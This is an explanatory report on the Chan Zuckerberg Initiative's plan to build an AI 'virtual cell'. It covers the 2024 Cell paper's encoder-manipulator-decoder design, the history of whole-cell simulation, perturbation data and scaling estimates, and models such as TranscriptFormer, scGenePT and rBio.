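# The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's plan to build a virtual cell

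## What a virtual cell is and how it became CZI's goal

A virtual cell is a computer model that simulates how a living cell works. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), the philanthropy that Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg founded in 2015, wants to build one by training an artificial intelligence model on measurements of a very large number of real cells. Suppose a biologist suspects that a certain gene limits how well T cells, a kind of immune cell, attack tumours. Today she silences the gene in cells in a dish, waits for them to respond and measures what has changed. With a working virtual cell, she could first use a computer to predict what silencing the gene would do in that type of cell. She could do the same for every other gene that afternoon, then test only the few interesting predictions in the laboratory.

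The plan's founding document is *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence*, a paper by Bunne, Roohani and colleagues published in *Cell* in December 2024. It sets out the design and priorities for an "AI virtual cell", a large neural network that learns from data to represent cells and predict their behaviour. The paper grew partly out of a workshop that CZI hosted, and four of its five senior authors list CZI as an affiliation. Eric Xing, one of the paper's other authors, is also building a virtual cell at his own firm, GenBio AI. He said in Axios' *The race to build a virtual cell* (2026) that the firm would soon release the first implementation of one.

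Much of the appeal of a virtual cell is that it could replace experiments that are too numerous to run. Humans have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins. Silencing them two at a time gives roughly 200 million combinations, and a biologist would have to test them all again in each type of cell, before trying any drugs. In the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Ground Truths Podcast With Eric Topol* (2025), Stephen Quake, then CZI's head of science, described cell biology as "90% experimental and 10% computational" and said that AI could reverse the ratio. That can only happen if the predictions are good enough for biologists to skip most of the experiments they would otherwise do.

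### What biologists can measure

A gene is a stretch of DNA with the instructions for a molecule, usually a protein. To use a gene, the cell first copies it into RNA. Almost all cells in a body carry the same genes, so a neuron differs from a liver cell largely because different genes are active in it. The set of RNA molecules in a cell, its transcriptome, shows which genes are active and how strongly. It describes the cell only indirectly, because it doesn't show how many proteins the cell has made, what shapes they have taken or where they are.

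Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the transcriptome of each cell separately. Researchers typically isolate the cells, break each one open, attach a molecular barcode to its RNA and read the barcoded molecules in a sequencing machine. This produces a large table with one row per cell, one column per gene and a count of RNA molecules in each entry. The method misses much of the RNA, so a count of zero may mean that the gene was silent or that its RNA wasn't detected.

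Sequencing a cell requires breaking it open, which kills it, so a biologist cannot sequence the same cell twice. She can instead sequence a thousand cells one day and a thousand of their sister cells the next, and infer from the two groups how a typical cell changed overnight.

It is also hard to tell cause from effect in snapshots of undisturbed cells. Two genes may be active together because one switches on the other, or because a third switches on both. To find out, biologists make a perturbation, a deliberate change such as adding a drug or silencing a gene. One standard method is CRISPRi knockdown, which uses a CRISPR protein that can no longer cut DNA. A short guide RNA leads the protein to the start of the chosen gene, where it hinders the copying of the gene into RNA. This reduces the gene's activity, though often not to zero, and leaves the DNA intact.

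Perturb-seq combines the two techniques. Researchers add a library of guides to a pool of cells so that most cells take up one guide, then sequence the whole pool. From each cell's data, they can identify the gene its guide silenced and the resulting transcriptome. Cells whose guide matches no gene serve as controls. One experiment can cover thousands of genes, which makes the method very useful for training models.

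In machine learning terms, answering the biologist's question requires a function. It takes the transcriptome of an untreated cell, *x*, and a perturbation, *p*, and returns a predicted transcriptome, *f*(*x*, *p*). A neural network is a function of this kind with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer changes the parameters little by little to bring the predictions closer to the measurements. Ideally, each training example would show the same cell before and after the perturbation. Sequencing cannot measure the same cell twice, so developers have to compare a group of predicted cells with a group of measured cells, or simply compare the two groups' averages.

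Many developers begin with a foundation model, a large network that they train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. For cells, the network might learn to fill in hidden values in transcriptomes from many tissues. A large network can memorise its training examples, so doing well on them proves little. In an informative test, the model has to beat a simple baseline, such as predicting that silencing a gene changes nothing, on perturbations or cell types that the developers held back.

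### The older way: writing the cell down

Biologists were simulating cells long before they had data on this scale. They wrote down the processes as equations and rules, and took the numbers from experiments. A textbook case is the amount *m* of one gene's RNA:

d*m*/d*t* = *k* − *γm*

The cell makes the RNA at rate *k* and breaks down a fixed fraction *γ* of it in each unit of time, so the amount settles at *k*/*γ*. If a knockdown cuts *k* by 80%, the RNA settles 80% lower. Every term has a meaning, so a biologist who doubts the answer can see which number to measure.

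Karr, Sanghvi and colleagues (2012), in *A Whole-Cell Computational Model Predicts Phenotype from Genotype*, applied this approach to an entire organism, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium of the human urogenital tract with 525 genes. (Bunne and colleagues, who credit the model as the first of a whole cell, give 482 genes and misname the organism *Mycobacterium*.) The team split the cell's life into 28 processes and modeled each with the mathematics that suited it. For metabolism they used flux-balance analysis, which finds a set of reaction rates at which the cell produces each chemical as fast as it uses it up. They treated the decay of RNA and protein as random events with a known average rate.

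The program runs the 28 sub-models in a loop. At the start of each simulated second, it divides the cell's supplies among them. Each sub-model then calculates its own effect over that second as if the others were not changing anything. The program updates the 16 variables that describe the cell's state and starts the next second. The run ends when the cell divides or reaches a time limit. To find out what a gene does, the researchers deleted it at the start of a run, and they did this 3,011 times. So in 2012 a program could already answer this kind of biological question for one very small bacterium.

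Karr and colleagues drew on more than 900 publications and over 1,900 measured parameters, but some published values were inconsistent. For example, the published figure for the DNA in each cell was less than a third of the calculated mass of the chromosome. The finished model accounted for 68% of the variation in gene activity in data that had been used to build it. The model was also checked against outside data from a different bacterium, *Escherichia coli*. Its concentrations of small molecules were within a factor of ten of the measured values for every molecule in one compilation and for 70% of them in another.

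Researchers are still pursuing this approach. The University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026) announced a supercomputer simulation, in three dimensions and over time, of a bacterium with a minimal genome. It is considerably more detailed than the model from fourteen years earlier, but it also simulates a bacterium chosen because it contains so little.

Bunne and colleagues give three reasons why such models fall short, especially for human cells. A cell works on many scales at once, from atoms to tissues, and what happens on one scale does not simply add up to what happens on the next. It also runs many processes together, including gene regulation, metabolism and signalling, and each involves many molecules that change form and interact with different partners. Humans have some 20,000 protein-coding genes and hundreds of cell types, so nobody could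 repeat for them what the 2012 team did by hand for one type of cell with 525 genes.

Their last reason is that most of these processes are nonlinear, so a small change in input can produce a large or complicated change in output. For example, a gene's output might depend on the amount *a* of a protein that switches it on, through a standard formula in which the output is *a*⁴/(1 + *a*⁴) of its maximum. Halving the protein from 4 to 2 lowers the output only from over 99% to 94%, but halving it from 1 to ½ lowers the output from 50% to 6%. A modeller who has the starting amount slightly wrong can therefore get the effect of a knockdown badly wrong, and a chain of such genes can compound the error.

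Replacing the equations with a neural network removes none of these difficulties. Researchers no longer have to write the rules, but they need data from which the network can learn them. Bunne and colleagues argue that this trade-off is now worthwhile because measurements of cells have been doubling every six months and AI can already predict the shapes of proteins from their sequences. Emma Lundberg, a Stanford bioengineer and one of the paper's senior authors, told Stanford University (2024) that AI could take the field "beyond assumptions and hunches", and called the modelling of human cells the "holy grail of biology". Bunne and colleagues acknowledge that a learned model may predict that silencing a gene will change a cell without identifying the mechanism. In that case, they suggest using the model to narrow down which mechanisms are worth investigating.

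### How CZI came to the goal

CZI's scientific mission is older than its interest in virtual cells. In *Supporting Scientific Research to Cure, Prevent, or Manage All Diseases*, Zuckerberg (2016) pledged $3 billion over a decade towards that goal, which he hoped to reach within his children's lifetime. Of this, $600 million went to the first project, a research centre called the Biohub that would bring together engineers and scientists from Stanford and two University of California campuses. He argued that breakthroughs had tended to follow new tools such as the microscope and DNA sequencing, so CZI would build tools, but he did not mention a model of the cell.

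In September 2023, *Chan Zuckerberg Science To Build AI GPU Cluster To Model Cell Systems* (2023) announced that CZI would pay for a computing system of more than 1,000 GPUs, the chips used to train neural networks, to give scientists "predictive models of healthy and diseased cells". Zuckerberg went further and asked for models that could predict every type and state of cell from the genome. Quake spoke of a "virtual biology simulator" and called it a natural evolution of the previous seven years' work. His claim had some basis, since CZI's CELLxGENE software already held standardised data on more than 50 million single cells, though CZI had gathered the data as a reference for biologists.

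In 2024, "virtual cell" became CZI's main term for its goal. In March, according to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Advancing Scientific Discovery With AI*, CZI set up an AI advisory group and a residency programme for AI researchers to speed up "virtual cell models". A few weeks later, Chan called AI-powered virtual cells "our next big bet" in *How AI can uncover the laws of biology*. She expected that doctors would one day use them to predict whether a cancer drug would work before prescribing it, but warned that the models would take time to develop. By October, Quake was describing virtual cells for "any and all cell types across tissues, individuals or conditions" in *Exploring new frontiers in AI-driven biomedical research*. Chan (2025) remained more cautious, listing what virtual cells might do for drug discovery and rare diseases but adding that there was "no guarantee we achieve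 all that".

In 2025 CZI formally committed to building a virtual cell. Biohub's *4 scientific grand challenges to transform human health* lists building "an AI-based virtual cell model to predict and understand cellular behavior" first, followed by challenges in imaging, inflammation and the immune system. CZI gave itself ten years to meet all four challenges and was still looking for someone to lead the first.

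The reorganisation of November 2025 filled that gap. CZI united its scientific teams in a single organisation called Biohub, the name of its 2016 research centre. Biohub's *Launching the first large-scale scientific initiative combining frontier AI with frontier biology* announced that the staff of EvolutionaryScale, a company known for AI models of proteins, would join, and that its co-founder Alex Rives would become head of science, in charge of experiments and data as well as AI. Putting an AI researcher in charge of the laboratories suggests that the founders now expect discoveries to come from AI. In a press release the same day, Biohub (2025) promised a tenfold increase in computing, to 10,000 GPUs by 2028.

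The wording of the goals also changed. The first grand challenge was now a "unified" AI model of the cell that would predict how cells behave "within the human body", which is harder to check than behaviour in a dish. The mission on disease went from "cure, prevent or manage" to "cure or prevent", which makes it harder to achieve because managing a disease is the easiest of the three. Zuckerberg used the shorter form even when recalling the original aim, and added that AI might make it possible "much sooner" than the end of the century.

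Biohub's statements in 2026 put more weight on accuracy. When it launched the Virtual Biology Initiative, its programme to produce training data, Biohub (2026) wrote that a "high-accuracy predictive model of the cell" was becoming possible to envision, but would take orders of magnitude more data than now exist. In Biohub's October announcement, *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026), Rives spoke of "an accurate predictive model of biology" rather than of the cell. In the same announcement, Nicole Kleinstreuer of the US National Institutes of Health, a partner in the programme, described a narrower goal, models that can "predict how any cell responds to an intervention". Her goal is the easiest to test, because a laboratory can make the intervention and compare the result with the prediction. None of these statements specifies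 how accurate the prediction has to be.

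## The design proposed in the 2024 Cell paper

In their *Cell* paper, Bunne and colleagues make the fullest argument that such a model could be built, and they propose a design for it. The paper's 42 authors work at universities, companies and philanthropies, including Stanford, the drug company Genentech, the non-profit Arc Institute, Microsoft Research and Google Research. Half of them list CZI, one of its Biohubs or its imaging institute as an affiliation. Quake told Topol (2025) that the guests at the CZI workshop included "biologists who don't trust any of this". The paper does not identify these sceptics or show whether any of them co-wrote it.

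The declaration of interests covers four authors. Charlotte Bunne and Aviv Regev, one of the senior authors, worked for Genentech. Regev also held shares in its parent company, Roche, and was named as an inventor on patent filings for single-cell sequencing and Perturb-seq, two methods that would supply the model's training data. Lundberg advised CZI and several companies, and Nicholas Sofroniew worked for EvolutionaryScale, whose staff later joined Biohub. CZI also helped to fund Lundberg and another senior author, Jure Leskovec. Many of the people arguing for the project therefore had a stake in it, which is normal for a research agenda.

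### What researchers should be able to do with it

Bunne and colleagues define an AI virtual cell by its uses. It should let researchers place any cell in one common representation, regardless of its species or how it was measured. It should also let them predict how the cell will behave and change, including after untested perturbations, and uncover the mechanisms responsible. Finally, it should let them run experiments on a computer to test hypotheses and decide which data to collect next in the laboratory.

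A common representation is meant to let the model apply what it learns about one kind of cell to another. Macrophages are immune cells found in many tissues, and microglia are their counterparts in the brain. A model trained on data from inflamed macrophages might predict an inflammatory state of microglia that nobody has yet observed. Researchers could also specify the state they want and use the model to predict which intervention would produce it. Other virtual experiments would replace an expensive measurement with a cheap one, for instance by estimating a cell's transcriptome from a microscope image of the unstained cell.

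### How the parts fit together

The design combines universal representations with virtual instruments. A universal representation is a list of numbers, or vector, that encodes the state of a molecule, a cell or a tissue. A neural network learns which numbers to assign, and should give similar vectors to things that behave alike. A virtual instrument is a neural network that takes such a vector as its input. An instrument called a decoder turns the vector into something a biologist can read, such as a cell-type label or the activity of each gene, while a manipulator turns it into another vector, such as one encoding the same cell's state after a drug.

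The function that predicts a perturbed transcriptome then splits into three steps:

*f*(*x*, *p*) = *D*(*M*(*E*(*x*), *p*))

The encoder *E* turns the measured transcriptome *x* into a vector, the manipulator *M* changes the vector according to the perturbation *p*, and the decoder *D* turns the result back into gene activity. Bunne told Topol that the team had separated representations from instruments because a virtual cell would need many different instruments. A laboratory could then build an instrument for its own purpose and share it without retraining everything else. However, all the instruments depend on the same encoder, so none can recover a detail of the cell that the encoder discards.

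The lowest of the three layers of representation is for molecules. DNA, RNA and proteins are chains of a few kinds of unit, so biologists can write each one as a string of letters, which suits a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Developers hide some of the letters and train the network to fill them in from the rest. At each step, the transformer updates its numbers for every letter using information from the other letters, including distant ones, an operation called self-attention. Bunne and colleagues lean towards representing letters rather than individual atoms. Atomic models would cover more kinds of molecule, but they need far more computing, have less data to learn from and cannot yet represent the full range of molecular motion.

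The second layer represents a cell by combining the vectors of its molecules with their amounts and, where possible, their locations and the time of measurement. Transformers also suit this layer, because the RNA molecules in a cell have no order and a transformer ignores order unless developers add information about position. Self-attention between genes also loosely resembles the way genes influence one another. If each gene is represented by a vector based on its sequence, a mouse gene's vector should be close to that of its human counterpart, which would help the representation work across species.

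This layer would start with transcriptomes, the most plentiful data, and use images to capture the cell's layout and movement. For images, the paper proposes convolutional networks, which pass small filters over an image to pick out local patterns, or vision transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another and often do better when the whole scene matters. Standard versions need changes because, as Bunne explained to Topol, they expect three colour channels, whereas an image of cells may show up to 150 proteins, and each study chooses different ones.

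The third layer represents a tissue as a graph in which each cell is a point joined by lines to its neighbours. A graph neural network updates each cell's vector using its neighbours' vectors. After two rounds, a cell's vector also includes information from its neighbours' neighbours, and further rounds bring in information from more distant cells. This fits the biology, because nearby cells send each other chemical signals. The layers should also let researchers trace an effect from molecules to tissues. For example, a mutation that changes a protein's sequence changes the protein's molecular vector, then the vector of every cell that makes the protein, and then the vector of the tissue.

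Manipulators have to predict a range of outcomes, because two T cells with the same knockdown can respond differently. For this, Bunne and colleagues suggest diffusion models, which many image generators use. A diffusion model starts with random numbers and turns them step by step into a plausible example, here the vector of a perturbed cell. Running it a thousand times gives a thousand different cells. A related method, flow matching, learns to move a whole population of cells from one state to another. The network learns a velocity *v*, and each cell's vector *z* follows

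d*z*/d*t* = *v*(*z*, *t*, *p*)

from the untreated state to the perturbed one. Developers can train it on one sample of untreated cells and another of treated cells, which is useful when sequencing destroys every cell it measures.

The perturbation is also represented as a vector. For a knockdown, this could be the molecular vector of the silenced gene, and for a drug, a summary of its chemical properties. A biologist could ask about the effect of silencing a gene that nobody has silenced before, because that gene already has a vector, probably close to those of better-studied genes. The paper treats none of these choices of network as final, and notes that developers could often swap one type for another with some loss of accuracy, speed or ability to generalise.

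### One query, step by step

Suppose a biologist wants to know what silencing gene A would do to a T cell. All the numbers in this example are invented, and a real model would handle thousands of genes and use much longer vectors. She has measured the activity of genes A, B and C as 10, 6 and 2. The encoder turns these measurements into the vector (*z*₁, *z*₂) = (1, 0.2). The decoder uses three simple formulas:

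A = 10*z*₁  B = 4*z*₁ + 10*z*₂  C = 5 − 3*z*₁

For the vector (1, 0.2) they give 10, 6 and 2 again, so the encoder has lost nothing.

She now applies a manipulator for silencing gene A. To estimate its uncertainty, the developers have trained three versions of it from different random starting points, an arrangement called an ensemble. All three versions lower *z*₁ to 0.2, but they set *z*₂ to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7. The decoder turns the three new vectors into gene activity:

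| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured before the knockdown | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Predicted, version 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| Predicted, version 2 | 2 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| Predicted, version 3 | 2 | 7.8 | 4.4 |
| Average prediction | 2 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

All three versions predict that gene A falls by 80% and gene C more than doubles. For gene B, two versions predict a fall and the third predicts a rise, so the average of 4.8 is not very reliable.

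The disagreement helps her choose the next experiment. Suppose the three versions predict that silencing another gene, D, would put gene B at 5.9, 6.0 and 6.1 respectively. That experiment would probably improve the model little, so the laboratory silences gene A first. If gene B turns out to be at 3, the developers add the result to the training data and retrain the manipulators. Machine learning researchers call this process active learning. A biologist with a practical aim, such as producing T cells with as much gene C activity as possible, might instead try the knockdown with the highest predicted value for C, even if the three versions gave similar predictions.

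The versions can agree and still be wrong, because they have all learned from the same data and can all make the same mistake. This method of choosing experiments would then steer the laboratory away from those that could reveal it. Bunne and colleagues therefore also want predictions to be well calibrated, meaning that results given a 90% chance occur about 90% of the time, which can be checked only with new measurements.

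*Beyond Representation* (Bunne and Regev, 2026), an essay by two of the 2024 paper's authors, explains what the loop would require of laboratories. Bunne and Regev point out that biologists have usually finished a large experiment before analysing it. A model learns more if they spread the same resources over many smaller rounds and use each result to plan the next. Scientists may then have to accept some rounds that are not the best ones for their own question. The essay also gives AI agents a larger role. The 2024 paper presented them mainly as assistants that would help people use the model, but Bunne and Regev expect them to propose hypotheses, instruct laboratory robots and use the results to choose the next experiment.

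### How its authors would judge it

Bunne and colleagues write that the question of how to build trust in a virtual cell may be more important than how to build one. They would judge it partly by whether it generalises to cell types and genetic backgrounds missing from its training data. One test they suggest is to have the model predict an unfamiliar cell's gene activity from the cell's shape. Another is to have it predict the next image in a microscope film. They consider such tests urgent because the tests are useful and well defined.

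Unfamiliarity is harder to define. According to the paper, a new cell type may run the same genetic programmes as known ones, and a new molecule may have relatives in the training data. A model could therefore do well on microglia by treating them as macrophages. That might still be useful, but a biologist could have made the same guess without a model. To detect this, a test needs a baseline, such as the response of the most similar known cell type, and the paper does not specify one.

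"How to Build the Virtual Cell with Artificial Intelligence" also proposes judging a virtual cell by whether it leads to new biology. The researchers expect its most useful early results to be hypotheses that a laboratory can check, for example by measuring how fast cells grow or whether two proteins still bind to each other. Success at producing such hypotheses is harder to score than prediction error, but it is closer to what biologists want. Average error can be low even when a model misses the few genes that matter, and biologists could still benefit from a model that is often wrong if its best suggestions succeed more often than their own.

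### What they concede

The paper calls for a model that uncovers mechanisms, but it also says that researchers "may have to forgo" fully mechanistic models and might recover some of the explanation afterwards. Because the design has layers, a researcher could ask which genes or proteins contributed most to a prediction. But a gene that contributes to the network's prediction may not cause the effect in the cell. Bunne and Regev address this problem more directly, writing that without a clear mechanism it is hard to tell "genuine insight from spurious correlation". They add that prediction alone is not enough and that biologists will still need small validation experiments.

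The design is also weak at modeling change over time. Bunne and colleagues note that foundation models still handle molecular motion poorly even in protein research, where AI has done best, and they expect similar trouble with cells. Many signals in a cell depend on weak, brief contacts between molecules. The relevant timescales range from picoseconds for the fastest reactions to decades for the decline of neurons. Flow matching does not solve this on its own. With one sample of cells taken before a drug is given and another taken a day later, the network can learn to connect the two, but the path it produces between them is a guess.

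They answer that some predictions may succeed without a good model of dynamics. The T cell query is an example, since it requires predicting only the cell's state at whatever time after a knockdown the training experiments measured. This is a reasonable defence of starting now, but it also means the first useful version may be much narrower than a simulator of cells. In 2026, Bunne and Regev still described existing foundation models as first steps towards virtual cells.

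### Privacy, diversity and responsible use

One use Bunne and colleagues envisage is a virtual cell for each patient, which doctors would build from the patient's genome, blood cells, tissue images and health records and update regularly. This would require very sensitive data, yet they also want open datasets that reflect human diversity in ancestry, sex and geography, since a model trained mostly on one population may work poorly for others. They call combining this diversity with privacy a principal challenge but offer no technical solution. They also want developers to guard against falsified training data and to work with ethicists and regulators from the start. Because training and running the models will become more expensive, they call for a shared platform that gives scientists access. They expect virtual cells to help people design new biological systems but do not discuss deliberate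 misuse.

### A primer for a roadmap

Bunne and colleagues describe the paper as a primer for a research agenda and roadmap that others would still have to write. It lists six grand challenges:

- agreeing on what a virtual cell must do and how to test it
- keeping its predictions consistent across scales and kinds of measurement
- balancing usefulness against interpretability
- building a framework for collaboration
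- making sure that everyone benefits and that people use the models responsibly
- finding out which kinds of data are most worth collecting

None of the six has a deadline, a budget or a score that would count as success.

The authors have given more specific timelines elsewhere. In Stanford University's *Scientists call for all-out, global effort to create an AI virtual cell* (2024), Lundberg said that fully functional models might not be available "for a decade or more". Three months later, Quake gave Topol an estimate of ten years for cell biology to become mostly computational. EPFL's *AI-Powered Virtual Cell Could Become Biology's Universal Simulator* quotes Bunne calling the paper a "highly ambitious long-term vision" and hoping for answers to many mysteries of health and disease "in this century".

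Lundberg compared the scale of the work to that of the Human Genome Project. Quake said the genome project had turned a biological problem into a chemical one, working out the structure of a substance in a test tube, and would be over once scientists had the structure. But he told Topol it was much more "ambiguous" what a virtual cell would do and when it would be finished.

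## The data a virtual cell needs and what CZI has produced

Bunne and colleagues give no figure for how much data an AI virtual cell would need. They argue that even one human cell is so large a system that it is hard to work out the amount from first principles. They cite the Short Read Archive, a public store of sequencing data that holds over 14 petabytes, more than 1,000 times the size of the dataset used to train ChatGPT. But much of that data may be redundant. The thousandth sample of a common laboratory cell line takes up as much disk space as the first, but a model probably learns much less from it. They therefore want thorough studies of how quickly models improve as their training data grow.

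They are more definite about the kind of data. Biologists normally design an experiment to test a hypothesis, but a model that should work on any cell needs data from a wide range of cells. It also has to learn which differences between cells matter. If one cell has a lower count for a gene than its neighbour, the sequencing may have missed some RNA, the gene may have been less active by chance, or the two cells may be in different states. A model can learn to tell these cases apart only if laboratories repeat measurements under the same conditions.

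The data should also cover change over time. Bunne and colleagues think existing cell atlases could help with slow processes such as tissue formation, but faster processes need new datasets, for example from films of living cells. Data on perturbations are harder still to collect, because scientists can do few controlled experiments inside people. The paper suggests using organoids, which are small three-dimensional tissues grown in the laboratory, and experimenting on a wide range of other species. A few species, such as humans, mice and the bacterium *E. coli*, dominate current databases, and models trained on these databases pick up the bias.

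### More combinations than anyone can test

No laboratory could measure every perturbation. The number of ways to choose two genes from *n* is *n*(*n* − 1)/2, which for 20,000 genes gives 199,990,000, the 200 million pairs mentioned earlier. Suppose that a laboratory needs 100 cells to measure each perturbation reliably. For one type of cell, it would need:

| Genes silenced together | Possible perturbations | Cells needed |
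|---|---|---|
| One | 20,000 | 2 million |
| Two | 200 million | 20 billion |
| Three | 1.3 trillion | 130 trillion |

On this assumption, a billion cells would be enough to silence every gene individually in 500 cell types, but only 5% of the pairs of genes in a single type. Testing different drugs, doses, times and donors would multiply the number of cells needed.

So even a very large dataset can only be a sample, and the model has to predict the rest. Some predictions are easy, because when two genes do unrelated jobs, the effect of silencing both may be close to the sum of the separate effects. The useful pairs are those whose combined effect differs from this sum, for instance because either gene can do the other's job and the cell is harmed only when it loses both. A dataset has to include enough such pairs for a model to learn when they occur. Bunne and colleagues conclude that researchers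 need new methods for exploring these combinations, since there are too many to go through even on a computer.

### Biohub's case for more data

Biohub's leaders see data as the main bottleneck. In *If AI Can Model Cells, Science Can Deliver Cures*, Chan (2026) writes that AI "needs to see biology" before it can simulate it, and that nobody has ever observed or measured most of what cells do. She cites AI's success with proteins, where models could learn from large public databases, and says that cells still lack an equivalent. The analogy is reasonable but makes the task look easier than it is. A protein's sequence largely determines its shape, so one good measurement can serve as a training example for decades, but a cell's transcriptome depends on its type, its surroundings and when it is measured.

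Between April and October 2026, Rives's target for the amount of data rose from roughly ten billion cells to trillions, an increase of a hundredfold or more. In April, he said that most current datasets covered about a billion cells and that he hoped for at least ten times more, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*. In October, he put current data at hundreds of millions of cells and said that an accurate model would need billions and eventually trillions, according to KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*.

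Nobody yet has good grounds for choosing between these figures. In language models, error tends to fall with the amount of training data *N* according to a scaling law of roughly this form:

error = *E*₀ + *c*/*N*^*α*

The exponent *α* determines how quickly more data reduces error. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as much data halves the part of the error that data can remove. If *α* is 0.1, halving it takes about 1,000 times as much. Starting from a billion cells, that means ten billion cells in the first case and a trillion in the second, which is about the gap between Rives's two targets. He acknowledged to Axios that "we don't yet know what the slope of the scaling law is" for cells. Axios also reports him saying that predictions become exponentially more useful as data grow, which is hard to reconcile with not knowing the slope.

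*E*₀ is the error that remains no matter how much more of the same data the model is trained on. Transcriptomes leave out the amounts, shapes and positions of proteins, so a model trained on trillions of them could still fail on questions that depend on those properties. This supports Biohub's spending on imaging and is a reason not to use the number of cells as the main measure of progress. The evidence so far is mixed on whether more data improves predictions of how cells respond to perturbations.

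### What CZI has collected

CZI's largest finished contribution is CELLxGENE, software for searching, analysing and labelling single-cell data from many laboratories. CZI puts the data into a standard format so that a model can learn from all of it together. The collection has grown from more than 50 million cells in 2023 to at least 74 million, the number used to train a model that CZI released with an early version of its model platform. At that time, a section for machine learning, the Census, included over 33 million human cells. The Census sends developers the data in portions, so they don't have to load the whole collection into memory, and shuffles the cells, so a model doesn't train on all the liver cells and then all the neurons.

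CELLxGENE's data are mainly observational. They record which cells exist in healthy and diseased tissue and which genes those cells use. A model can learn from them what a T cell looks like, but much less about what the cell would do if a biologist silenced a gene, because genes that are active together need not affect each other. Perturbation data directly record the effects of an intervention. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *GEN, STAT cite CZI datasets and models as advancements* contrasts CELLxGENE's observational data with a public Perturb-seq dataset from Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company that uses AI.

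The Billion Cells Project, which CZI launched in 2025, is meant to supply more of the second kind of data. CZI's announcement, *CZI launches Billion Cells Project with 10x Genomics, Ultima Genomics*, set a target of one billion cells and named mapping genetic perturbations across cell types and tissues as a main use. The first datasets were to include data from mice, zebrafish and human cells taken from tissue. 10x Genomics provides the technology that prepares the cells, Ultima Genomics provides the sequencing machines, and both companies are helping to lower the cost. Illumina's similarly named Billion Cell Atlas is a separate project.

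Using the same equipment throughout also helps keep the data consistent. Two laboratories with different machines can get different counts from identical cells, and a model may then learn to recognise the laboratory instead of the biology. Patricia Brennan, CZI's vice-president of science technology, described this sort of inconsistency as a bottleneck in its own right. She told Buntz (2025), in *CZI and NVIDIA expand virtual cell push with open models and benchmarks*, that scientists are eager to share, but "getting the data into consistent, usable forms is not easy". The project cannot remove the problem for the whole field. Bunne and colleagues expect laboratory technology to change too fast for everyone to settle on one platform, so they want models that can handle data of uneven origin and quality.

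By April 2026 the project had grown to 17 studies at institutions including MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and the Genome Institute of Singapore, according to Biohub. Biohub's announcement did not include the number of cells measured so far. At the launch, CZI had promised to deliver on "a short timescale" but gave no date, so outsiders cannot tell whether the project is on schedule.

Biohub is also working on a perturbation dataset with Tahoe Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, and the Arc Institute. In a post reproduced in OncoDaily's *Biohub Partners with Tahoe Therapeutics and Arc Institute on Virtual Cell Models*, Chan said the dataset would contain more than 120 million cells and 225,000 "perturbation interactions", and called it the largest of its kind. That is about 530 cells per interaction. The dataset would be a substantial resource for training, but even if every interaction were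 a different pair of silenced genes, it would cover only about a thousandth of the pairs in one cell type. Biohub plans to make the data public eventually.

### The models built on these data

The early platform offered several models, each doing one part of what the *Cell* paper proposed. CZI and its collaborators built two of them, SubCell and scGenePT. SubCell turns microscope images into vectors that reflect where proteins are in the cell. Its developers used images of the proteins of 13,147 genes from the Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-based project that maps human proteins. They cropped the images around each cell, trained vision transformers on the crops without human labels, and evaluated the models on images from another collection, OpenCell. A biologist can use SubCell to see which proteins move when a virus infects a cell.

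CELL-Diff, a diffusion model from the wider scientific community, links the molecular layer to the cellular one. Given a protein's sequence, it generates an image of where the protein would appear in a cell, and it can also generate a sequence from an image. scGenePT predicts the effects of perturbations, such as silencing a gene. It builds on scGPT, a transcriptomic foundation model developed outside CZI, and adds to each gene's vector a second vector that a language model has derived from text about the gene. If the training data contain few experiments on a gene but biologists have written a lot about it, the text may help the model predict the effect of silencing it.

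TranscriptFormer, which came later, is closer to a general model of the cell. CZI trained it on CELLxGENE and other public datasets, and describes it as a generative model that works across species. A generative model of transcriptomes learns which combinations of gene activity are likely in a real cell. Given some of a cell's genes, it can estimate which others are active and how strongly. TranscriptFormer represents each gene by the protein it encodes, much as Bunne and colleagues had suggested, so it can apply what it has learned about well-studied animals to cells from other animals. Researchers can use its vectors to identify cell types.

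CELLxGENE records mainly undisturbed cells. If a model trained on it recognises cells well, that is only weak evidence that it can predict how cells respond to perturbations, so this ability needs a separate test.

rBio uses a cell model to train a language model, so that a biologist can ask about a perturbation in ordinary English. During training, the language model gets a question such as whether silencing gene A would change the activity of gene B in a certain type of cell. It writes out some reasoning and answers yes or no. The cell model estimates how likely the effect is, and the training program turns this estimate into a reward. If the cell model puts the chance at 80%, for example, "yes" might earn 0.8 points and "no" 0.2. The program then adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more common. Developers can generate as many questions as they like this way without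 running an experiment for each one.

The cell model is an imperfect substitute for laboratory experiments. Where its predictions are wrong, training rewards rBio for matching them, and rBio may learn to produce fluent explanations for the errors. If the cell model has learned correlations from observational data, rBio could present them as causes. A fair test of rBio has to compare its answers with measurements from real perturbations.

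CZI's teams have produced other specialised models. GREmLN processes a transcriptome using networks of genes known to regulate one another. scLDM uses diffusion to generate the transcriptomes of individual cells. VariantFormer predicts from a person's DNA how active their genes are in different tissues.

Biohub's prominent model release of 2026 was about proteins. Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026) reported in May that it included a protein language model, a structure prediction model, and an atlas of 6.8 billion proteins with 1.1 billion predicted structures. The release strengthens the molecular layer of the *Cell* paper's design, which was already the most advanced layer. The predicted structures now outnumber the cells that the Billion Cells Project aims to measure, which gives some idea of how far ahead proteins are.

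### A shared platform and common tests

CZI distributes its own and other groups' models through the Virtual Cells Platform. Each model comes with a card that describes its training data, purpose and test results, and with a worked example that a biologist can run in a web browser. Brennan told Buntz that CZI wanted to stop each development from being "a one-off". In October 2025 CZI and the chip company NVIDIA expanded their work on the platform. They added two sets of NVIDIA models, MONAI for biomedical images and CodonFM for designing RNA medicines, and software for processing petabytes of biological data on GPUs.

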